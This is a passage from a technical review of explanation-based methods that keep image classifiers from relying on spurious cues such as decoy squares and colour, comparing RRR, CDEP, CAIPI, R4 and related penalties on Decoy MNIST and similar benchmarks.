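The method carries the split through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer is easy to split because its output is a sum of contributions, but other layers need a rule for dividing the result. CDEP then penalises the difference between the group's contribution and a target, which is zero for a decoy square. Because CDEP scores the whole group at once, it can also treat a combination of pixels differently from the individual pixels.

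On Decoy MNIST, an epoch of training took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with RRR and 4.7 with no penalty, and CDEP also used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues nevertheless describe CDEP as less computationally demanding than gradient penalties, because minimising it doesn't require derivatives of derivatives. It becomes more efficient when the early layers of a large network stay fixed and only the last ones are trained.

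Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2019, modify Integrated Gradients. Instead of one fixed baseline, they average over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and over points on the path from each baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D},\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

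Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black decoys zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at the square. Varying the baselines fixes this, since the difference is then usually not zero.

Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM heat maps in the penalty, but these maps are coarse, so penalising a small square can also affect the pixels around it. HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, also uses Grad-CAM, but it rewards weight on the right region instead of penalising weight on the wrong one. Shao and colleagues (2021) based their penalty on influence functions and called it "right for better reasons". With this method, computing the explanation itself requires second derivatives.

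CAIPI, by Teso and Kersting, has no penalty at all. When a person marks part of an image as irrelevant, CAIPI adds copies of the image to the training set with that part changed and the label kept. For the 7 with a square of shade 80, the copies would be the same 7 with squares of other shades. The copies work by making the cue less reliable. If each training image gets $c$ copies with shades drawn at random from the ten, the share of images with shade 80 that really are 7s is:

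$$\frac{1 + 0.1c}{1 + c}$$

This share is 100% with no copies, 55% with one copy per image and 25% with five. CAIPI works with any model, including those without gradients. But someone has to decide how to change the marked region, which is easy for a grey square and harder for something like a background that casts light on an animal. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer a penalty.

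### When the cue overlaps the object

Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties on two decoy datasets. The table gives average test accuracy over thirty runs, in percent.

| Dataset | No penalty | RRR | CDEP | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 10.0 |

On Decoy MNIST, all three penalties work about equally well. On ColorMNIST, where the cue is the digit's colour, RRR makes no difference. Expected gradients raised the score slightly, to 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

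A mask can isolate the corner square but not the colour of a stroke. Marking the strokes as irrelevant discourages the network from using either their shape or their colour, while marking only the background leaves it free to use colour.

Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$. A network could judge whether the pixel is part of a stroke from its brightness, $r + g + b$, which is the right reason, or it could rely on colour, using $r - b$, which is the wrong one. The gradients are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$, and their squared entries sum to 3 and 2, so a gradient penalty is larger for the right reason.

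A regulariser could in principle penalise differences between the three colour channels, since brightness has the same gradient in all of them. Rieger and colleagues tried this with expected gradients, on the advice of the method's inventors, but accuracy didn't rise above chance. One likely reason is that expected gradients multiply the gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For a pure red stroke on a black background, the red channel gets a score and the green and blue channels get none, even if the network uses only brightness.

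CDEP did better because Rieger and colleagues used it to penalise only the contributions of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, but the network still misclassified more than two thirds of the images. The penalty doesn't prevent a network from using the colour of a group of pixels.

Stopping a model from relying on a corner square is therefore weak evidence that a penalty would also stop it from relying on texture, lighting or skin tone, which are not confined to a separate region of the image.

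### Six methods on two decoy datasets

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a broader comparison on decoy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They gave every method a correct mask for every training image. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
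|---|---|---|
| Data without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Decoys, no correction | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| CAIPI | 98.9 | 87.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, every method came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained without decoys. The methods differed much more on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, where the oldest and simplest penalty did best. CDEP and the Grad-CAM penalty recovered only 60% and 66% of the lost accuracy there, so Friedrich and colleagues overstate the result when they say that all methods except HINT recovered the loss.

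They also tested the methods with faulty masks as a control. If a correction works by identifying what the network should ignore, an arbitrary mask shouldn't help. Arbitrary masks raised RRR's accuracy on Decoy MNIST by only 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 for correct ones. CDEP gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, it gained 12.2 and 18.4 points respectively. So most of CDEP's improvement in this study did not depend on the mask correctly locating the square. Perhaps its penalty regularises the network in a general way, as weight decay does. With the influence-function penalty, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy by 22 points on Decoy MNIST and 37 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST.

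On Decoy MNIST, RRR worked nearly as well with masks that covered only part of the square as with complete ones. With partial masks, CAIPI's gain fell from 20 points to 6.7 because the corrected copies still contained part of the cue.

Most of these experiments apply the correction from the start of training, but in practice people usually discover a problem in a finished model. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks on decoy data for 50 epochs before switching the correction on. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence-function penalty. With RRR, accuracy fell sharply before it rose. The influence-function penalty was slow and hard to optimise, and the team had to cap its loss to keep the gradients from exploding.

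### Marking the right region instead of the wrong one

HINT's failure on Decoy Fashion-MNIST is weak evidence that rewarding the right region generally works less well than penalising the wrong one. Friedrich and colleagues suspect this is the case, and their suspicion is reasonable, because a network can use the shirt and the square at once. But HINT gained 21 points on the same dataset with incomplete masks and nothing with correct ones, so the failure probably came from a problem with its settings.

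Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback. They trained models on two decoy versions of Fashion-MNIST, with Grad-CAM in the loss. One version had squares in random corners, and the other had the square in the same place for all images of a class. They scored the resulting heat maps with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

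| Measure | No feedback | "Look at the object" | "Ignore the square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with object, random corners | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap with object, fixed by class | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Test accuracy, random corners | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Test accuracy, fixed by class | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking the square is more valuable than marking the object, since it produced heat maps that matched the object better and slightly higher accuracy. But the networks trained without feedback were the most accurate. Their scores are close to the 89.1% that Friedrich and colleagues got without any decoys, and far above the 58.3% that Friedrich and colleagues' misled network got. Either the network never learned to rely on the squares, or the test images still contained a cue that predicted the class. Either way, the study compares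 the two kinds of feedback's effects on heat maps, not how well they correct a model that is right for the wrong reasons.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue for marking the region that shows why a label is correct. They think this is easier than listing all the ways a model might go wrong. They also object to adding an explanation penalty to the ordinary loss, because the gradients of the two terms can point in opposite directions and cancel out.

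Their method therefore alternates between two steps. The network consists of convolutional layers $f$, which extract features, and a final classifier, with an extra linear layer $m$ between them. In one step, the whole network learns from the labels as usual. In the other, the program blacks out everything except the marked region, which gives an image $x'$, and adjusts only $m$ to reduce:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x'))\;\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(m(f(x)))\bigr)$$

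The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The layer $m$ therefore learns to turn the features of the full image into those of the marked region alone.

The tests of the method used small training sets: drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, triangles pointing up or down, and photographs of two blue bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The decoys were squares whose position or colour indicated the class. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images without squares, after training with and without the decoys.

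| Training set | Labels only | RRR | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 foxes and cats, no decoys | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, decoys | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 100 triangles, no decoys | 68.7 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| 100 triangles, decoys | 60.6 | 57.5 | 78.4 |
| 60 birds, no decoys | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| 60 birds, decoys | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |

The two-step method does better in every comparison, but it is less clear that it corrects reliance on the decoy. On the foxes and cats, the decoys lowered accuracy by 23.6 points for the network trained on labels and by 17.5 for the two-step method, so they still misled it badly. About half of its lead remained when there were no decoys. On the birds, the decoys didn't lower the accuracy of the network trained on labels, so there is no sign that it relied on them. Tao and Shokri have good evidence that marking the right region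 helps a network learn from few examples, but weaker evidence that it removes a wrong reason.

RRR did no better than training on labels alone in two of the three tasks, and Tao and Shokri conclude that existing methods don't work well in practice. RRR's good results on other decoys make that conclusion hard to generalise. RRR was designed for masks of irrelevant regions, while the annotations in these tasks mark small relevant ones, such as the tip of a triangle.

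### Penalising gradients around each image

A gradient describes the network only at one point. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the function is flat at $x = 2$, so an RRR penalty there would be zero and the network could go on using $x$.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the training image. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". With $m$ as the mask and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the penalty is:

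$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \bigl\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \bigr\|$$

The shift $\xi$ changes only the masked pixels. For a decoy square, the penalty covers the gradient at shades within $\epsilon$ of the square's current shade. In the one-variable example, $\epsilon = 1.5$ would include $x = 0.5$, where the slope is 1, so the penalty would no longer be zero.

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for a real network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random shifts and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad shift step by step, like an attacker looking for an input that fools the network. Cert-R4 uses the range of values each masked pixel can take to calculate a range guaranteed to contain the gradient. Its estimate of the maximum is never too low, so if the estimate is small, the true maximum is small too.

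Ghitu and colleagues tested these methods on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy DERM, a set of skin images with a coloured patch in the corner. The table shows average accuracy across groups of test images, then accuracy on the worst group, both in percent.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 |
| RRR | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 |
| RRR with the perturbation method of Heo and colleagues | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 |
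| Rand-R4 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 |

Cert-R4 clearly outperforms the other methods on both datasets, while the two versions that need less computation are only slightly better than earlier methods. However, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when the team changed the number of layers in the network.

In an appendix to the paper, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images with masks, expecting accuracy to fall as masks became scarce. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy didn't change for any method that used weight decay, but it fell quickly when they moved the weight decay away from its original value. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay did more than the explanation penalty to make networks ignore the cue, or was at least necessary.

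This makes the improvement from 63.9% to 92.2% hard to interpret. The uncorrected network had no weight decay, so some of the gain credited to RRR may come from weight decay alone. Perhaps a network needs large weights to base its decision on 16 pixels, and weight decay penalises large weights. The 2017 result doesn't have this problem, since both of its networks had the same weight decay. Cert-R4 doesn't have it either, since it used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, where it failed only when it had no masks at all. On Decoy DERM, though, most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer.

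### How many annotations a correction needs

With a real confounder, people have to draw the masks, so it matters how many a method needs.

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, 5% of the training set, to make their network switch rules on the five-by-five images. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 masks were enough. With few masks spread over a large dataset, most batches contain none, and the network can go back to the old rule between annotated batches. Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR needed a few dozen masks to overcome the decoys, while CAIPI needed considerably more.

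Ghitu and colleagues advise putting quality before quantity. Masks that were too large harmed R4 the most, because they also penalised part of the object, while masks that were too small did little harm. Boxes drawn around a cue should therefore be tight.

Tao and Shokri compare costs in money. They quote prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box, and argue that boxes are worth the extra cost. On foxes and cats without decoys, their figures support this only for small datasets:

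| Training data | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images, labels and boxes | $4.80 | 79.9% |
| 500 images, labels only | $6.00 | 75.4% |
| 500 images, labels and boxes | $24.00 | 87.4% |
| 1,500 images, labels only | $18.00 | 88.1% |

Buying more labels did not help when the images contained decoys. The network trained only on labels scored 62.0% with 50 images and 60.1% with 1,000, because every additional image contained the same cue. This result supports annotation more strongly than the prices do.

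When people know the cue well enough to mark it, they may not need a penalty. Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that one could preprocess the data instead, and Tao and Shokri agree. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because human masks are imprecise and deleting the marked pixels can destroy useful information. These reasons hardly apply to Decoy MNIST, where the masks are perfect and the squares rarely matter for reading the digit. A fair test of a penalty would include a network trained on images with the masked pixels overwritten.

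### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers usually choose a penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data the network hasn't trained on. But if the validation images contain the cue, a network that relies on the cue does very well on them, and the best strength appears to be zero.

Friedrich and colleagues' results on Decoy Fashion-MNIST suggest how large this error can be. The uncorrected network scored 99.5% on the training images, where the cue predicts the label, but 58.3% on the test images. RRR scored 98.7% in training and 89.4% on the test, and the Grad-CAM penalty scored 90.2% and 78.6%. Accuracy on a validation set with the same cue would probably be close to training accuracy, so anyone who relied on it would choose the uncorrected network, which had the lowest test accuracy.

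Ross and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a rule that doesn't use validation accuracy. They increase $\lambda_1$ until the explanation penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal. In their experiment, test accuracy was highest in this range, and a tenfold error in $\lambda_1$ made little difference. When $\lambda_1$ was much larger, the penalty outweighed the cross-entropy and the network did no better than guessing.

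The rule has to be applied again for each network and dataset. Ross and colleagues used a $\lambda_1$ of 1,000, while Tao and Shokri, following the same rule for their RRR baseline on the drawings, used 0.001. One also can't tell from the rule whether the penalty works, since RRR didn't help on those drawings even though the terms were in balance.

The alternative is to tune the penalty on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. This finds a better value if one exists, but it uses information that practitioners usually lack. Anyone with enough of this data to tune a penalty could also use it to discover the problem, or add it to the training set. Rieger and colleagues chose their penalties for Decoy MNIST on a validation set, but didn't state whether the cue predicted the label in that set. If it didn't, the scores of 97% to 99% show how well the penalties perform with ideal tuning,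 which is better than a practitioner could expect.

Ghitu and colleagues found that accuracy on Decoy MNIST depended heavily on weight decay, which makes this problem worse. The balancing rule doesn't cover weight decay, and validation images that contain the cue can't be used to choose the right value either.

Bekkemoen and Langseth train a Bayesian network in the ordinary way, and an annotator then marks irrelevant regions in some of its explanations. Their method treats each mark as an additional observation that the activations that overlap with the region and affect the prediction should be zero. Probability theory determines how much these observations count compared with the labels, so they do not have to choose a penalty strength. The correction raised accuracy on their four-square version of Decoy MNIST from 72.5% to 97.0%, close to its level without decoys.

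If a cue has its own region and masks are available for the validation images, filling the marked pixels with random values turns an ordinary validation set into a cue-randomised one. Masks can therefore be used to tune a penalty as well as to apply it, provided that they cover the whole cue. This doesn't work for the colours in ColorMNIST, where the penalties also worked least well.

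## Whether the model changed or only its explanation

A penalty on explanations improves them almost automatically, because training directly reduces the cue's weight in them. This improvement does not show that the network has stopped using the cue.

### A small gradient at a cue the model uses

Suppose a model's output depends on a single cue, whose value $x$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\bigl(10(x - 0.5)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

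The slope of this curve is $10\,p(1-p)$, which is 2.5 at $x = 0.5$ but only about 0.07 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If every training image has a cue of exactly 0 or 1, the input gradient is small for all of them, even though changing the cue from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.007 to 0.993.

The RRR loss would catch this particular model, because the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which RRR penalises, is about 9.9 at $x = 0$. But this works only because the score inside the logistic function is a straight line. Suppose the score levels off as well:

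$$z(x) = 10\,\sigma\bigl(20(x - 0.5)\bigr) - 5$$

The output $\sigma(z)$ still goes from 0.007 to 0.993, but the slope of $z$ at either end is now about 0.009, so the RRR penalty almost disappears. A single saturated hidden unit can give $z$ this shape.

To exploit this on Decoy MNIST, a network would need a staircase-shaped response to shade, flat at each of the ten training shades and rising between them. Neighbouring shades differ by only a tenth of the brightness range, so the steps would have to be steep, which takes large weights. Ross and colleagues' corrected network evidently hadn't learned such a staircase, because it scored about 96% on squares with random shades, though its small gradients alone would not have ruled one out.

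### Why gradient penalties need smooth models

Heo and colleagues argue more generally that a gradient penalty constrains the model only at the training points, so it affects the model's behavior at other values of the cue only if the model changes slowly between them.

They analyse a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each input has a length scale, the distance one has to move along that input before the function changes much. There are two inputs, and the second is the cue. Heo and colleagues assume that the penalty has worked perfectly, so the slope in the cue's direction is zero at every training point. They then move the cue by $\delta$ and derive:

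$$f(x + [0,\delta]^\top) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\bigl(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\bigr)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to", and $\alpha/\beta$ is the expected value of one over the squared length scale. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact powers matter less than the factor $\alpha/\beta$. The prediction still changes when the cue does, and the change is small only if $\alpha/\beta$ is small, which requires choosing very smooth functions.

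In principle, one could smooth the function only in the cue's direction, but the usual tool for neural networks, weight decay, smooths it in every direction, including those that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Heo and colleagues find that, for a two-layer network with zero gradients at the training points, the remaining effect of the cue grows with the squared size of the weights. This plausibly explains why Ghitu and colleagues later found that corrections on Decoy MNIST depended so heavily on weight decay.

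In a small experiment that illustrates the argument, Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane where only the horizontal position should matter. With a gradient penalty but no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical at the training points but curved elsewhere, and adding strong weight decay straightened it.

### Training on altered cues

Instead of penalising the gradient, Heo and colleagues change the irrelevant region and require the network to keep giving the right answer. With $m$ as the mask and $\ell$ as the ordinary loss, they minimise:

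$$\sum_n \Bigl\{ \ell\bigl(f(x_n), y_n\bigr) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\bigr) \Bigr\}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ weights the extra term, and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any masked pixel. With the model $p(x)$ from the first example and $\kappa = 1$, the cue in an image of class 0 can be changed from 0 to 1, which cuts the probability of the correct class to 0.007. The loss there is $-\ln 0.007 \approx 5$, so training now strongly discourages reliance on the cue, although the cue's gradient was only 0.07.

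The team tried random changes, a step-by-step search for the worst change, and a calculation of the range of outputs that any allowed change could produce. R4, the method of Ghitu and colleagues, later applied the same three strategies to the gradient instead of the loss. For the Gaussian process, Heo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the remaining effect of the cue:

$$|f(x + [0,\delta]^\top) - f(x)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

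As in the first bound, $\alpha/\beta$ measures roughness. The last two factors are the largest change in the cue and the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance, measured along the cue, from any input to the nearest input where the trained model has a low loss. More thorough training reduces $C$, so this bound can be tight even for a function that isn't especially smooth.

#### Large irrelevant regions

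Perturbation works less well when the irrelevant region is large. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant inputs, all exactly equal to the label, and one relevant input that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. When training adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant one gets the weight:

$$w_{D+1} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant pixel, 0.38 for the 16 pixels of a decoy square, and 0.02 for the 392 pixels of half an MNIST image. The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so a model that averages many decoy pixels cancels most of the noise and still recovers the label.

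Their version of Decoy MNIST, in which a coloured patch fills half the image, is therefore a hard test for their own method. They altered the dataset because all the correction methods had done about equally well on the earlier version. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | All digits | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5 | 46.2 |
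| Random changes | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Search for the worst change | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Guaranteed range | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Guaranteed range and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

Perturbation alone did no better than the gradient penalty overall, but combining them solved most of the problem. Accuracy also rose from 19.1% to 67.6% when the limit on how much the search could change each pixel was raised from 0.1 to 3. Small changes presumably don't turn one digit's colour into another's, so the network can still use colour.

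To find out why the combination worked, Heo and colleagues measured input gradients on training images. On the decoy half of the image, the median gradient was 0.0023 for the network with the gradient penalty and 6.7 for the one with the guaranteed range, almost 3,000 times as large. The first network still misclassified more than a quarter of the test images, and its accuracy was only four points higher than the second network's, even though, judging by the gradients alone, only the first had stopped using the patch.

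The penalty had apparently reduced gradients everywhere, including on the digit. The ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 in the first network and 0.05 in the second.

A penalty on Integrated Gradients didn't solve the problem either. It reached only 26.7%, even though this explanation method follows the output along a whole path rather than only near the input.

### The wrong-reason score

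Heo and colleagues' comparison uses a single type of explanation. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) asked whether correcting a model through one explanation method also improves the maps of other methods. XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations and training continues with the corrections.

They used the wrong-reason score (WR), which Friedrich and colleagues had introduced in 2022:

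$$\mathrm{WR}(X, M) = \frac{\sum_i b_\alpha\bigl(\mathrm{norm}^+(\mathrm{expl}(X))\bigr)_i\, M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 on the decoy square and 0 elsewhere. The function $\mathrm{norm}^+$ drops negative values and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets pixels above a threshold $\alpha$ to 1 and the rest to 0. The score, WR, is the share of the square that the map highlights. If 4 of the square's 16 pixels exceed the threshold, WR is 25%.

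The score measures only the area inside the mask, so a map that highlighted the entire image would score 100%. Because of the rescaling, the score can also fall when another part of the image becomes brighter, even if the weight on the square stays the same.

The table gives average scores on Decoy MNIST, in percent. Each column is a method for explaining the finished network.

| Correction | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
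|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

All six corrections restored test accuracy to at least 96.6%. The penalties on input gradients and on Grad-CAM each worked best on their own type of map. RRR, the input-gradient penalty, also brought the score for Integrated Gradients, a closely related method, to zero. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a correction mainly improves the type of explanation used in training, and that other types show the model still relying on wrong reasons.

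The numbers support the first conclusion but not the second. The RRR network scored 98.8% on images with random squares, the same as a network trained without decoys, so it can't be relying on the square much. CAIPI is a useful comparison because it adds corrected images and doesn't train on explanations. Its network was just as accurate, but LIME still highlighted 37% of the square. Perhaps LIME highlights about a third of the square for any network that ignores it, much as Adebayo and colleagues' maps of normal models highlighted the hospital tag. WR scores for a network trained without decoys would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report any.

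By the same comparison, RRR seems to improve the explanation map more than the model's behaviour. RRR and CAIPI were about equally accurate, but the input gradient highlighted 7.3% of the square after CAIPI and none of it after RRR.

HINT, by contrast, raised accuracy by almost 18 points, but the maps hardly improved, and Grad-CAM, the method it trains on, highlighted more of the square than before. HINT rewards weight on the digit but doesn't penalise weight on the square. A high WR score therefore doesn't prove that a correction failed.

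Friedrich and colleagues recommend training on several explanations at once. Combining RRR with the Grad-CAM and influence-function penalties reduced both gradient scores to zero, the Grad-CAM score to 3.5% and the LIME score to 27.9%. Accuracy was 98.3%, slightly lower than with RRR alone, so the cleaner maps brought no measurable change in behaviour.

#### The matching scores from 2022

In their 2022 comparison, Friedrich and colleagues reported nearly the same scores for Decoy MNIST. They also covered Decoy Fashion-MNIST, where the corrections differed more in accuracy. All figures are percentages.

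| Correction | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| CAIPI | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The Grad-CAM penalty beat CAIPI on two of the three WR scores but was nine points less accurate, so choosing a network by those two scores would give the worse classifier. The penalty also lowered training accuracy to 90.2%, so it may have damaged the network's ability to recognise clothes instead of leaving it dependent on the square. WR doesn't measure how well the network recognises clothes or how much it depends on the square.

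The same study tested ISIC19, a set of skin photographs, some of which contain coloured patches that were not added as decoys. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the WR score for Grad-CAM from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the corrections are useful even without a gain in accuracy. But the numbers would be the same if the penalty had changed only the Grad-CAM maps. Accuracy could reveal a change in the model's behaviour only if the patches predicted the diagnosis less well in the test images than in the training images.

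### Masks can help without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether correcting a network's saliency maps is directly linked to better accuracy. They used training methods that rely on masks of the features an expert considers important, and these methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. But networks whose maps moved closer to the masks didn't reliably generalise better.

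If masks help but the maps don't show where, the masks may be working in some other way. Using masks that mark the wrong place can test this. In Friedrich and colleagues' 2022 test, arbitrary masks helped CDEP but hardly helped RRR, so the doubt applies only to some methods.

Viviano and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. The colour of the digits in ColorMNIST is an example.

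### Measuring behaviour and explanations together

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested both questions on the same networks, with several kinds of cue. Their dataset, a customised Fashion-MNIST or cFMNIST, places Fashion-MNIST clothing on backgrounds from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A program resizes and rotates each item and puts it at a random position, and the network has to classify the clothing. There is a clean version and one version for each of three cues:

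- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- a background whose CIFAR-10 class goes with the type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image

The cue matches the label with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Even at 0.95, the cue is wrong in 5% of training images, so the network sees some counterexamples, unlike in Decoy MNIST, where the cue always matches. One test set keeps the probability used in training, and the other lowers it to 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes.

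The team trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. As the cue became stronger, the uncorrected ResNet18 became more accurate on test images with the cue intact and less accurate on those with random cues, which confirms that it relied on the cue. The effect was largest for squares and tints.

#### Four training objectives

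Dembinsky and colleagues took their four objectives from VisFIS, a method Ying and colleagues published in 2022. They added each objective to the ordinary loss separately and then tried all four together. In the table, $E$ is the mask of the clothing and $\xi$ is an input-gradient map scaled to sum to 1.

| Objective | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification error on a copy that shows only the clothing, on a plain background |
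| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident predictions when a disc covers the clothing |
| Invariance | The share of the map outside the clothing, $\sum_i \xi_i(1 - E_i)$ |
| Alignment | The mismatch between map and mask, $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ |

All four use the mask, but only Invariance and Alignment act on the explanation. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the network learns from.

On test images with random cues, Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, while the two penalties on maps raised it by at most 1.6. Sufficiency worked best for squares and strong background cues. It helped less with tints because a tint also covers the clothing. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy. The combination did well on some squares but was often much less accurate on images with the cue intact, and the gains from the individual methods were not additive.

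None of the objectives noticeably improved networks trained on the clean version, so Sufficiency's gains probably came from reducing reliance on the cue rather than from a general benefit of extra training images. The results for the transformer were similar, though it was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

The reported gains may be somewhat too high. The team tried five strengths $\lambda$ for each objective and, according to the main text, reported the one with the highest accuracy on the random-cue test images. According to an appendix, they tuned $\lambda$ on the validation set instead. If they did use the test images, picking the best of five would produce a small gain even for an objective that had no effect. This would matter more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

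These weak results for penalties on maps are consistent with RRR's success on Decoy MNIST. RRR penalises the size of the gradient on 16 known pixels, whereas Invariance penalises the share of the map that lies outside the clothing. A network can lower that share by becoming more sensitive to the clothing, without changing its response to the cue.

#### Foreground preference

To measure what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on two sets of partial images. One shows only the clothing on a plain background. The other shows only the cue, which always matches the label. The foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

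$$\Phi_\lambda = A_{\mathrm{FG},\lambda} - A_{\mathrm{SC},\lambda}$$

A network that correctly classifies 60% of the clothing-only images and 85% of the cue-only images has a preference of −25 points, which means it relies more on the cue than on the clothing. With the coloured square, the uncorrected ResNet18 had a negative preference at every strength, even when the square was wrong in half the training images. With backgrounds and tints, its preference was negative only at high strengths.

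The preference for clothing can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising the cue without getting better at recognising the clothing, so Dembinsky and colleagues report accuracy on each. Uncertainty sometimes lowered both accuracies. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing, again mainly for squares and strong background cues.

This measure favours Sufficiency, which trains the network on images in the same format as the clothing-only test, with clothing on a plain background. Some of its improvement could come from familiarity with that format. But Sufficiency also did best on the test images with random cues, which don't have this problem because they look like ordinary training images.

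#### Plausibility and faithfulness

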